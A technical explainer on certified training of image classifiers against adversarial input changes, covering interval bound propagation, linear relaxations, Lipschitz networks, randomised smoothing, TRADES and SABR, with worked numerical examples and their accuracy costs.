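# Training neural networks with bounds on worst-case risk, and what it costs in accuracy

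## Clean loss, worst-case loss and the risks that tests miss

Ordinary training minimises a network's average error on example data. Training with a bound on worst-case risk adds a second term to minimise, which is a computable upper bound on a risk the developer cannot measure, such as the error on inputs that an attacker will choose later. Researchers developed most of these methods on image classifiers, and the resulting networks usually classify ordinary images less accurately than conventional networks do.

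### Scores, margins and loss

A neural network is a stack of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a matrix of weights, a vector of constants and an activation function. The layer multiplies its input by the matrix, adds the constants, and applies the function to each resulting number. The usual activation function in this field is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A classifier is a network whose last layer produces a numerical score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score.

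A network with three classes might give a photograph of a cat scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for truck, and so predict cat. The margin over an incorrect class is the correct class's score minus that class's score, so the margins are 1 over dog and 3 over truck. The network misclassifies the image if any margin is negative.

Training needs a measure of error that changes smoothly with the weights, and for classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total, which gives cat a probability of about 0.71. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, 0.35. It can also be calculated from the margins alone, as ln(1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻³), and it falls when any margin grows. A lower limit on every margin therefore gives an upper limit on the loss.

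The clean loss is the average loss over unmodified data. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly.

### Inputs that a test set does not contain

A test set is a sample of images not used in training. Accuracy on it is a good estimate of accuracy on later images from the same source. But an attacker can search outside that source for images the network gets wrong.

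Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how far apart clean and worst-case accuracy can be. Their ordinary network correctly classified 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When an attack could change every pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, accuracy fell to 0%. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the inputs that the network assigned to one class with more than 90% confidence spread across about 3,060 of those dimensions, while natural images of a class spread across 10 to 20. They argue that a region spanning so many dimensions passes close to almost any image, so a small change can move the image into the wrong class. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions resisted attacks better. The explanation remains a hypothesis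 because it rests on this correlation and a toy model of ellipsoids, but the measured fall to 0% does not depend on it.

A defence has to state which changes it covers. The threat set is the collection of changed versions of an example that the defence assumes an attacker can produce, and the radius, ε, is its size. Most work on certified training lets every pixel value move independently by at most ε. At ε = 8/255, a pixel of brightness 100 can take any value from 92 to 108. For an image x with correct class y and a network f:

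threat set C(x) = all images x′ in which no value differs from x by more than ε

worst-case loss(x, y) = maximum of loss(f(x′), y) over all x′ in C(x)

The unmodified image belongs to its own threat set, so the worst-case loss is never below the clean loss. An image that has been rotated, or that shows the object with a sticker on it, usually falls outside the set, where a low worst-case loss gives no protection.

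### Why exact computation is hard

Checking every possible image is infeasible. Even if brightness changes only in whole steps, each of the 3,072 numbers can take up to 17 values, and the number of combinations can have 3,780 digits. Probably no other method is fast on every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on input and output is NP-complete. A solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. A fast algorithm for one such problem would give fast algorithms for all of them.

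The proof turns a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a neural network. A 3-SAT puzzle consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause at once. Katz and colleagues give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause, a ReLU computes

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

where the q's are the clause's three entries. The result is 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 if none is. The output adds up the clauses, so with n clauses it can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A few more ReLUs rule out inputs that are not close to 0 or 1. Any program that could quickly decide whether the output reaches n would quickly solve 3-SAT.

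The difficulty arises because each ReLU can be on or off. For a fixed pattern of states, the network is a linear function and the question is easy, but n ReLUs can have 2ⁿ patterns.

The problem remains hard even when the shape of the network is restricted. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, proved this for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, proved it for deep networks only four neurons wide that take a single number between 0 and 1 as input. A robustness certificate is a claim about every input, and they showed that deciding whether such a claim holds is coNP-complete, where coNP is the corresponding class for "no such input exists". Approximate answers can also be hard to compute. Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation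 of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, showed that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of about ln n of the smallest change that fools a network of n neurons. They measured the size of a change as the sum of all the pixel differences.

These theorems concern the hardest networks of a given kind, and a particular network can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues themselves proved several properties of 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs. Certified training relies on this difference because it looks for weights that allow a proof with little computation.

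### Values below and above the true worst case

An attack searches the threat set for a damaging image, usually by following the gradient of the loss uphill. Whatever it finds is a member of the set, so the loss there cannot exceed the maximum. A bound calculation examines no individual image. It derives a lower limit on each margin that holds throughout the threat set, and converts those limits into an upper limit on the loss. The result is a sound bound if it can never lie below the true worst-case loss. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, sets out both inequalities, which together give

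loss at the attack's image ≤ worst-case loss ≤ computed upper bound.

Suppose an attack on the cat photograph finds a version with scores of 1.4 for cat, 1.6 for dog and −1 for truck. The margin over dog is now −0.2, the prediction is dog, and the loss is 0.84. Suppose also that a bound calculation shows that the margin over dog is at least −0.5 and the margin over truck is at least 1.2 everywhere in the threat set. The worst-case loss is therefore between 0.84 and 1.08. If both lower bounds on the margins were positive, no image in the set could change the prediction.

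Adversarial training minimises the loss that an attack finds, but a stronger attack may later find a higher loss. Certified training, in its simplest form, minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. This limits the loss whichever attack is used, but the bound may be far above the true worst-case loss, and training can then sacrifice accuracy to guard against losses that no attack could cause. Interval bound propagation, which calculates the bound by passing lower and upper limits for every neuron through the network, needs the least computation of these methods, but its bound is very loose.

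### The common objective

Written for any risk of this kind, the quantity that training minimises is

clean loss + λ × (upper bound on the hidden risk).

The hidden risk is the expected error that ordinary test data do not reveal. Training minimizes the clean loss plus λ times the bound. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much clean loss is worth accepting for a given reduction in the bound. At λ = 0, this is ordinary training. Suppose one network has a clean loss of 0.2 and a bound of 2.0, and another has a clean loss of 0.5 and a bound of 0.8. At λ = 0.1 their totals are 0.40 and 0.58, so the first network, which is more accurate, has the lower total. At λ = 1 the totals are 2.2 and 1.3, so the second does. The totals are equal at λ = 0.25.

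Papers write the weight in different ways. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, multiply the clean loss by 1 − w and the robust loss by w, which amounts to λ = w/(1 − w). Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe an early method in which the share of the clean loss falls from 1 to 0 during training. Even when that share is 0, training still controls the clean loss, because a sound bound on the worst-case loss is also a bound on the clean loss. No value of λ is inherently correct, and Kaulen and colleagues argue that a comparison of methods should cover the whole range of trade-offs, since a single setting can favour one method by accident.

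Researchers have applied this scheme to four hidden risks. Most of this work concerns changed inputs, the case described so far. Here the defender knows the labels and chooses the threat set, but does not know which image in the set an attacker will send.

An attacker who plants a backdoor in a model makes it assign inputs that carry a secret pattern, the trigger, to a class the attacker chose. The model behaves normally on all other inputs. In *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) consider a defender who has such a model and a small set of clean images but knows neither the trigger nor the target class. Their objective is the clean risk plus λ times the backdoor risk. They cannot minimise the backdoor risk directly, so they replace it with an upper bound.

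An attacker can poison training data by adding or altering some of the examples the model learns from. The defender may assume a limit on how many examples are affected but does not know which ones, so the bound has to hold for every way of tampering within that limit.

The remaining risk, a high loss on an unlabelled group, can arise without an attacker. A model with 95% accuracy overall can be wrong on 60% of a group that makes up 5% of the data, if its error rate on the rest of the data is about 2%. The defender does not know who belongs to the group or what its members have in common, and at most assumes a minimum size for it.

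### Three accuracies and the accuracy cost

The inequality between attacks and bounds also applies to the two ways researchers measure accuracy on changed inputs. Adversarial accuracy is the share of test examples that the network still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier, a program that searches for proofs, establishes that no input in the threat set changes the prediction.

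| Images | Unmodified image | Attack | Verifier | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | correct | fails | finds a proof | robust |
| 5 | correct | fails | runs out of time | robust |
| 6 | correct | fails | runs out of time | a stronger attack would succeed |
| 7–9 | correct | succeeds | no proof exists | not robust |
| 10 | wrong | unnecessary | no proof exists | not robust |

Clean accuracy is 90%, adversarial accuracy 60% and certified accuracy 40%. The network is robust on five images, so its true robust accuracy is 50%, which lies between the 60% estimated by the attack and the 40% certified by the verifier. Images 5 and 6 get the same test results, so the tester can't tell them apart.

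On real networks the two estimates can be far apart. Mao and colleagues trained one architecture on CIFAR-10 in several ways, with a radius of 2/255. Adversarial training gave 88.67% clean and 72.41% adversarial accuracy. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image and proved none of the first ten robust, so certified accuracy was about zero. This reflects the time limit and the difficulty of the proofs, and does not show that the network is fragile. Training with interval bounds gave 67.49% clean, 56.10% adversarial and 55.99% certified accuracy, so that network's true robust accuracy is known to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

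The drop in accuracy is the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained model minus that of the defended model, in percentage points. With the same architecture, ordinary training reached 91.27%, so the drop was 2.6 points for adversarial training and 23.8 for interval bounds.

The measured loss of accuracy depends on which ordinary model serves as the baseline. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with several baselines. For the CIFAR-10 models with a radius of 8/255, the average loss was 12.0 points against the best ordinary model on record and 7.6 points against an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture. The larger figure includes the effects of differences in architecture and training data that are unrelated to the defence.

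## Computing an upper bound when inputs can be changed

Interval bound propagation (IBP), which lowered clean accuracy by 23.8 points in Mao and colleagues' comparison, uses only simple arithmetic. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) made IBP practical for training larger networks. Kaulen and colleagues report that the best certified training methods still relied on it in 2026.

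### From limits on pixels to a limit on the loss

Each input to a layer lies in an interval with a centre μ and a half-width r, which means between μ − r and μ + r. In the first layer, the centres are the pixel values of the unmodified image and every half-width is ε. For a linear layer with matrix W and constants b, the output intervals have

centre = Wμ + b

half-width = |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with all minus signs removed. The second rule holds because an input that moves by at most r changes an output by at most r times the absolute value of its weight. In the worst case these changes all push the output in the same direction, so their sizes add up.

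ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of an interval gives the ends of the output interval. An interval from −2 to 3 becomes 0 to 3, and an interval from −2 to −1 becomes the single value 0.

A margin is the difference between two scores, so it is a linear function of the last hidden layer. Gowal and colleagues subtract the rival class's weights from the correct class's weights and then apply the linear rule once. The lower limit on the margin is the centre minus the half-width. Replacing the actual margins with these lower limits in the cross-entropy formula gives the bounded loss.

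The first set of intervals is the threat set itself. If one layer's intervals contain every value its neurons can take, the linear and ReLU rules produce intervals that do the same for the next layer. Every margin that an attacker can cause is therefore at or above its lower limit, so the bounded loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

The bound can be too high for two reasons. First, the intervals allow combinations of neuron values that no image produces, as the example below shows. Second, when there are several rival classes, the bounded loss is calculated as if a single image gave the lowest margin over all of them, but the image with the lowest margin over dog may differ from the one with the lowest margin over truck.

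IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. On a small network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training data) for ordinary training, 3.5 seconds for IBP and 8.5 seconds for adversarial training.

### An example with two hidden units

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one margin:

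h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

margin = h₁ + h₂ − 1.5

At the input (1, 0), both hidden units equal 1 and the margin is 0.5, so the prediction is correct. Now let each input change by up to ε = 0.2.

The two input intervals have centres 1 and 0, and both have half-width 0.2. The sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both have centre 1 and half-width 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, because the minus sign disappears in |W|. Each sum therefore lies between 0.6 and 1.4. ReLU leaves both intervals unchanged because they are positive. The margin has centre 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 and half-width 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so its lower limit is −0.3.

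The true worst case is better than that. Both sums stay positive throughout the threat set, so the ReLUs have no effect there and

margin = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) − 1.5 = 2x₁ − 1.5.

The smallest possible x₁ is 0.8, which gives a margin of 0.1, so no allowed change makes the network misclassify this input. IBP cannot prove this because it keeps a separate interval for each unit and doesn't track that both depend on the same x₂. It adds the minima of h₁ and h₂, which cannot occur together because h₁ falls to 0.6 only when x₂ is −0.2 and h₂ falls to 0.6 only when x₂ is +0.2.

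With two classes, cross-entropy reduces to the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)):

| | Margin | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified input | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| True worst case | 0.1 | 0.644 |
| Interval bound | −0.3 | 0.854 |

The same example shows why Gowal and colleagues combine the subtraction of scores with the last layer. Suppose the correct class's score is 2h₁ + h₂ and the rival's is h₁ + 1.5, which gives the same margin. Computing a separate interval for each score gives at least 1.8 for the correct class and at most 2.9 for the rival, so the lower limit on the margin would be −1.1 instead of −0.3.

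IBP can still be useful because training can change the weights in ways that make the bound tighter. A network with the margin 2 × ReLU(x₁) − 1.5 gives exactly the same margins throughout this threat set. Its interval bound is 0.1, the true value, because the calculation doesn't involve x₂. Gowal and colleagues found that networks move towards weights of this kind during training. They compared IBP's upper limit on the error rate with the limit from a much slower solver, and on their CIFAR-10 networks the two differed by about half a percentage point at a radius of 8/255 but by about six points at 2/255.

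### The training objective and its schedules

Gowal and colleagues minimise

κ × clean loss + (1 − κ) × bounded loss,

which is the common objective with λ = (1 − κ)/κ. At κ = 1/2, the two-unit network's total is 0.5 × 0.474 + 0.5 × 0.854 = 0.664.

Training starts as ordinary training, with κ = 1 and ε = 0. After a warm-up period, κ falls linearly to 0.5 or 0, and ε rises linearly to its final value. For MNIST, Gowal and colleagues used 60,000 training steps, with 2,000 for the warm-up and 10,000 for changing κ and ε. For CIFAR-10, they used 100,000 steps, with 5,000 for the warm-up and 50,000 for changing κ and ε. The final ε on CIFAR-10 was 10% larger than the radius at which they wanted robustness.

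The gradual increase in ε is essential. When Gowal and colleagues left it out on MNIST at a radius of 0.4, every network failed to learn. None exceeded 11.35% accuracy, which is what a network gets by labeling every test image "1".

The likely reason is that an untrained network has very wide intervals, which put the lower limits on the margins far below zero and make the bounded loss very large. Training can reduce this loss quickly by switching neurons off. If the upper limit on a neuron's input is below zero, ReLU outputs 0 for every image in the threat set, so the neuron's output interval has no width. If a whole layer switches off, the network gives the same scores to every image. With ten classes and equal scores, the bounded loss is only ln 10, or about 2.3, even though the network has learned nothing about the images. A neuron that is off also passes no gradient back, so it is hard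 to switch on again. Starting at ε = 0 avoids this because the intervals have no width at first, and the network can learn to classify before they grow.

The κ schedule has a smaller role. It keeps some weight on the clean loss while the bounds are loose, and Gowal and colleagues found that it raised clean accuracy. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained IBP networks with κ = 0 from the start. Some of the networks did not converge when ε also rose quickly.

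### Better starting weights and shorter schedules

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculated how quickly the intervals widen in an untrained network. The width of a neuron's interval is the sum of the widths of its inputs, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. ReLU then halves the average width. This follows from symmetry, since the random starting weights make an interval from −1 to 3 as likely as one from −3 to 1. After ReLU their widths are 3 and 1, an average of 2, where each was 4 before. For a layer with n inputs per neuron, the average width therefore grows by a factor of

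(n/2) × average absolute weight.

Standard initial weights are too large for computing tight interval bounds. They are sized to keep the variance of the neurons' values steady from layer to layer, which works because positive and negative terms in an ordinary sum partly cancel. Interval widths only add up, so they grow with each layer. For Xavier initialisation, a common choice, Shi and colleagues give a growth factor of √n/4, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. This is about 45 for a layer in their experiments with 32,768 inputs.

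They instead draw each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation √(2π)/n. The average absolute weight is then 2/n, and the growth factor is exactly 1.

This only controls the widths at the start, so they make two further changes. One is to put batch normalisation after every layer. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's values to a stable mean and variance, which shifts the centres of the intervals towards zero and leaves fewer neurons permanently off. The other is to add two penalties while ε is rising. The tightness penalty for layer i is proportional to

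max(0, τ − (average width at the input)/(average width at layer i)),

where τ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. At τ = 0.5, a layer incurs no penalty until its intervals are more than twice as wide as those at the input. The second penalty concerns neurons that are on for the whole threat set and neurons that are off for the whole threat set. It compares how much each group contributes to the mean and variance of the layer's interval centres, and it applies when either group contributes much more than the other. The weight of both penalties falls to zero as ε reaches its final value.

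With these changes, Shi and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks in 160 epochs, compared with 2,000 to 3,200 in earlier work. They still increased ε gradually, over 80 epochs, but used no separate clean-loss term once the increase began.

Their tests of the separate parts suggest that the starting weights matter less than the theory implies. Batch normalisation in every layer lowered the share of test images without a correct, proved prediction from 69.4% to 67.0%. Adding the new starting weights raised it slightly, to 67.6%, and adding both penalties as well lowered it to 65.6%. Shi and colleagues suggest that the small weights reduce the variance of the network's outputs, which slows early learning, when ε is still small. The calculation of the growth factor also leaves out batch normalisation, which rescales the intervals. According to Kaulen and colleagues, all the leading methods use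 the penalties.

### Linear relaxations

IBP fails on the two-unit example because it reduces each neuron to a pair of numbers. A linear relaxation instead bounds each neuron by linear functions of the previous layer, so it can track how several neurons depend on the same input.

Let z be the value that enters a ReLU, with lower limit ℓ and upper limit u. If both limits are positive, ReLU(z) = z. If both are negative, ReLU(z) = 0. Both cases are already linear and need no approximation. If ℓ is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and its output lies between two straight lines:

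αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

The lower line is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the points on the ReLU's graph at z = ℓ and z = u. With ℓ = −1 and u = 3, the upper line is 0.75(z + 1), so at z = 0 the upper bound is 0.75, although the true output is 0.

In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) replace each unstable ReLU with the triangle of points above both 0 and z and below the upper line. Finding the smallest margin is then a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. Its solution is a lower bound on the network's true smallest margin, because the triangles contain every value the real network can produce.

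Solving a linear program for every training image and every rival class would take far too long, so Wong and Kolter use duality. Each of these linear programs has a dual, a companion maximisation problem. Any solution that satisfies the dual's constraints has a value no higher than the original program's minimum, so it gives a valid lower limit, though not necessarily the best one. They obtain such a solution from a single backward pass through a modified copy of the network, in which each unstable ReLU becomes multiplication by u/(u − ℓ). Applying the same calculation layer by layer gives the limits ℓ and u.

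Zhang and colleagues' method, CROWN-IBP, also works backwards, but takes the limits on the hidden layers from IBP. It proceeds as follows:

1. Write the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each ReLU output by a line. If its coefficient is positive, use the lower line, and if it is negative, use the upper line. The result can only be lower than the true margin.
3. Substitute the formula for the previous linear layer and collect the terms.
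4. Repeat until only pixels remain, then set each pixel to whichever end of its interval makes the expression smallest.

In the two-unit example, IBP has already bounded both sums between 0.6 and 1.4. Both ReLUs are therefore stable, so step 2 replaces h₁ with x₁ + x₂ and h₂ with x₁ − x₂ without error. The x₂ terms cancel, leaving 2x₁ − 1.5. Its smallest value is 2 × 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.1, which is the true worst case. Wong and Kolter's dual bound is also 0.1.

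At ε = 0.6, both ReLUs are unstable, since the sums range from −0.2 to 2.2. The true worst margin is −0.7, at the input (0.4, 0). IBP gives −1.5. Wong and Kolter's lower line has slope 2.2/2.4, and their bound is about −0.77. Zhang and colleagues set the slope α to 1 when u > |ℓ| and to 0 otherwise. Here α = 1, which again gives the exact bound. Neither relaxation is guaranteed to be exact once some neurons are unstable.

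A linear relaxation can also be looser than IBP. For a single neuron with ℓ = −1 and u = 3, the rule sets α = 1, so the lower line is z itself and allows an output of −1. IBP gives a lower limit of 0, since ReLU is never negative. Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN, the full version of the backward method, can be much looser than IBP on networks trained with IBP. On an MNIST network at a radius of 0.3, IBP failed to prove a correct prediction for 10.7% of test images, while CROWN failed for 65.3%.

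Computation time is a further difficulty. In a network with L layers of n neurons each, full CROWN takes about L × n times as long as an ordinary pass, because it runs a backward calculation for every hidden neuron. CROWN-IBP runs one only for each class. Gowal and colleagues found that the small MNIST network that took 3.5 seconds per epoch with IBP took two minutes with a faster, approximate version of Wong and Kolter's method. Loss fusion, a later refinement of CROWN-IBP, bounds the loss directly instead of each margin. According to Shi and colleagues, it requires close to the same amount of computation as ordinary training.

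Zhang and colleagues use the relaxation mainly to get through the unstable early phase. Their lower limit on each margin is

(1 − β) × IBP limit + β × CROWN-IBP limit.

An average of two sound lower limits is also sound. At β = 1/2, the two-unit example has a limit of −0.1 and a loss of 0.744. In most of their experiments, β fell from 1 to 0 while ε rose, so training ended with pure IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they kept β = 1 throughout. They moved away from the relaxation at larger radii because training with a tighter bound often produced a worse network there.

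### Lipschitz networks

The methods so far calculate a new bound for every image. A Lipschitz network has a single limit on how fast its scores can change, and this limit holds everywhere. A function F has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two inputs x and x′,

distance between F(x) and F(x′) ≤ L × distance between x and x′.

Distance here is usually Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. In Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks, the central theorem turns this limit into a certified radius:

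radius = margin/(√2 × L),

where the margin is the highest score minus the second-highest. If the input moves a distance d, the scores move at most L × d. The margin falls fastest when the highest score drops and the second-highest rises by the same amount, and in that case it falls by √2 × L × d. It cannot reach zero before d equals the radius. One ordinary pass through the network supplies the margin, so certification costs almost nothing. The certificate shows only that the prediction is stable. If the network is wrong about an image, it stays wrong throughout the radius.

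Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a constant for the whole network. ReLU has constant 1, and a linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector. In the two-unit example, the first layer stretches every change by √2, and adding h₁ and h₂ can contribute another factor of √2, so the constant of the margin is 2. Because this constant applies to the margin rather than to a pair of scores, the radius is 0.5/2 = 0.25. This is exact, because the prediction changes at x₁ = 0.75. But the certificate does not cover the whole square threat set with ε = 0.2, whose corners are about 0.28 away from (1, 0). The distance to the corners, relative to ε, grows with the number of pixels. For the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, the smallest ball that contains the threat set has a radius of about 55ε.

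The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually too large to give a useful bound for an ordinarily trained network. Designers therefore limit each layer's constant by construction. Brau and colleagues describe the most common choice, in which every layer has a constant of at most 1, so the whole network does too. Standard attention layers have no Lipschitz constant, so attention needs separate treatment.

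A fixed constant also restricts how sharply the scores can change between two similar images of different classes, which can reduce accuracy. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) describes L as the control for the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, with lower values favouring robustness. The constant has to be in place during training, because multiplying a finished network's scores by ten also multiplies both the margin and L by ten, which leaves the radius unchanged.

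Training also has to produce large margins. A common loss subtracts an offset ξ from the correct class's score before calculating the cross-entropy, which lowers every margin by ξ. If ξ = √2 × L × ε, this loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because no allowed change can lower a margin by more than ξ. In practice, developers tune ξ.

Chiron and colleagues choose L automatically. After each epoch they calculate the temperature T, the number that the network's scores should be divided by to make its confidence best match its accuracy on held-out images. They then replace L by L/T, which lowers L if the network is overconfident (T > 1) and raises it if the network is underconfident (T < 1). The process settles where T = 1. In one of their experiments it settled at L ≈ 32, far from the usual 1. The rule is a convenient way to pick one point on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.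 Varying ξ gives other points, which a developer who needs more robustness may prefer.

*Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound* (Lee, Lee and Park, 2020) combines a Lipschitz ball with intervals. At each layer, the method calculates both and keeps only the values that lie within both. Suppose the input in the two-unit example can move a Euclidean distance of 0.2. Intervals alone replace the circle of possible inputs with a square and give each sum a half-width of 0.4. The Lipschitz calculation gives 0.28, so the method keeps 0.28. The training loss is (1 − λ) × clean loss + λ × bounded loss. Both λ and ε start at zero and rise during training, as in Gowal and colleagues' schedules.

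### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing computes a guarantee from a classifier's predictions on noisy inputs, without bounding the network's internal calculations. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and predicts the most frequent class. If that class has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up has probability p_B, the prediction is constant within a Euclidean radius of R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from these probabilities alone, because some classifier with the same probabilities changes its prediction just beyond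 R. The probabilities are estimated by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with high probability, and each certificate takes many passes through the network. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) trains for a large radius directly. Its loss is cross-entropy + λ × max(0, ε + γ − R), where γ is a small positive number, λ is at least 1/γ, and the second term applies only to images that the smoothed classifier gets right. If such an image has a radius below ε, the second term is at least 1, so it is an upper bound on the error from images that are classified correctly but not robustly enough. Counting votes gives no usable gradient, so during training MACER averages the class probabilities of the noisy copies.

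## Losses that combine attacks with bounds

Training on interval bounds lowers clean accuracy because the bounds overstate the worst-case loss, while adversarial training produces networks that a verifier can rarely certify. Most of the leading certified training methods now use a loss between the adversarial loss and the interval bound. Such a loss is usually not a sound bound, so any guarantee has to come from a verifier run on the trained network.

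### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived TRADES, a form of adversarial training, from an upper bound on the error under attack. They split this error into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error.

The robust error is the share of examples for which the network misclassifies at least one input in the threat set. The boundary error is the share that the network classifies correctly but where an allowed change would alter the prediction. Of the ten images in the earlier table of attack and verifier results, image 10 is misclassified even without any change, and images 6 to 9 are classified correctly but not robustly. The clean error is therefore 10%, the boundary error 40% and the robust error 50%.

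Each example adds either 0 or 1 to these counts, so they have no useful gradient. TRADES replaces them with smoother quantities. With two classes, let y be 1 or −1, and let f(x) be a score whose sign is the prediction. A change from x to x′ alters the prediction if f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs, which makes their product negative. Now take a loss φ that is never negative and is at least 1 whenever its argument is zero or below, such as the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z). For any k > 0,

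boundary error ≤ average over the data of the maximum of φ(k × f(x) × f(x′)) over all x′ in C(x).

The maximum is at least 1 if some allowed change alters the prediction, and at least 0 otherwise. In the two-unit network, the score is 0.5 at the unmodified input and 0.1 in the worst case, so the smallest product is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The hinge loss is then 0.95 at k = 1 and 0 at k = 20. The correct value is 0 because no allowed change alters the prediction.

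An older result on such losses bounds the clean error. With the hinge loss, the clean error exceeds its lowest possible value by no more than the average of φ(f(x) × y) exceeds its own lowest possible value. Adding the two bounds gives an upper bound on the robust error. Zhang, Xing and colleagues also constructed cases in which this combined bound is arbitrarily close to exact, so no tighter bound of this kind can hold for all data.

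For more than two classes, they move the weight outside the loss and minimise

clean loss + k × maximum over x′ in C(x) of the difference between the predictions for x and x′.

This has the form of the common objective, with λ = k. The second term compares the network's predictions with each other, so it needs no label. When Zhang, Xing and colleagues raised k from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7% and adversarial accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6%.

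Computing the maximum exactly is infeasible, so TRADES estimates it with an attack. The attack first adds slight random noise to the image, because the gradient of the difference is zero at the image itself. It then takes several steps in the direction that increases the difference, moving back into the threat set whenever a step leaves it. The attack may miss the worst point, so the trained quantity is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. On a task with two handwritten digits, the two sides of the theorem differed by less than 0.007, but that measurement also relied on an attack.

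The choice of difference measure can also invalidate the bound. The version in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If an attack moves a two-class margin from 0.01 to −0.01, the prediction changes, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00005. So even the exact maximum of this divergence would not bound the boundary error.

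### Leaving the guarantee to a verifier

Training with a sound bound tighter than the interval bound often makes the network worse, as the results with linear relaxations showed. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, attribute this to the optimisation problem, which becomes harder as the bound becomes tighter. To reduce the accuracy lost in interval training, they and others therefore kept interval arithmetic, which is easy to train with, and gave up soundness.

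Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, call training methods of this kind unsound. An unsound method can produce a network that the verifier fails to certify, but it cannot produce a false certificate, because the verifier works from the finished weights and does not use the training loss.

The verifiers in this work use branch and bound:

1. Compute a lower limit on every margin, usually with a linear relaxation. If all the limits are positive, the image is certified.
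2. Run an attack. If it finds a misclassified input, the image is not robust.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU and split the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. The neuron is linear in each case, so the limits become tighter.
4. Repeat for each case until all have positive margins, an attack succeeds or time runs out.

This procedure would eventually reach an answer for every image, but it can take too long, so testers set a time limit. De Palma allowed up to 600 seconds per image.

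For the two-unit network at ε = 0.2, a linear relaxation proves robustness without splitting. The proof is valid whether the weights came from ordinary, adversarial or interval training.

### SABR: a small box around an attack

SABR, short for small adversarial bounding regions, computes interval bounds for only part of the threat set. For each training image, Müller, Eckert and colleagues

1. run an attack to find a damaging input,
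2. choose a radius τ smaller than ε,
3. move the damaging input towards the original image until a box of radius τ around it fits inside the threat set, and
4. compute the IBP loss for that box.

In the two-unit example, suppose the attack finds the worst input (0.8, 0), and let τ be 0.1, half of ε. The centre of the box moves to (0.9, 0). Both sums then have centre 0.9 and half-width 0.2, so each is at least 0.7. The lower limit on the margin is 0.7 + 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.1, and the loss is 0.744, between the true worst-case loss of 0.644 and the full interval bound of 0.854.

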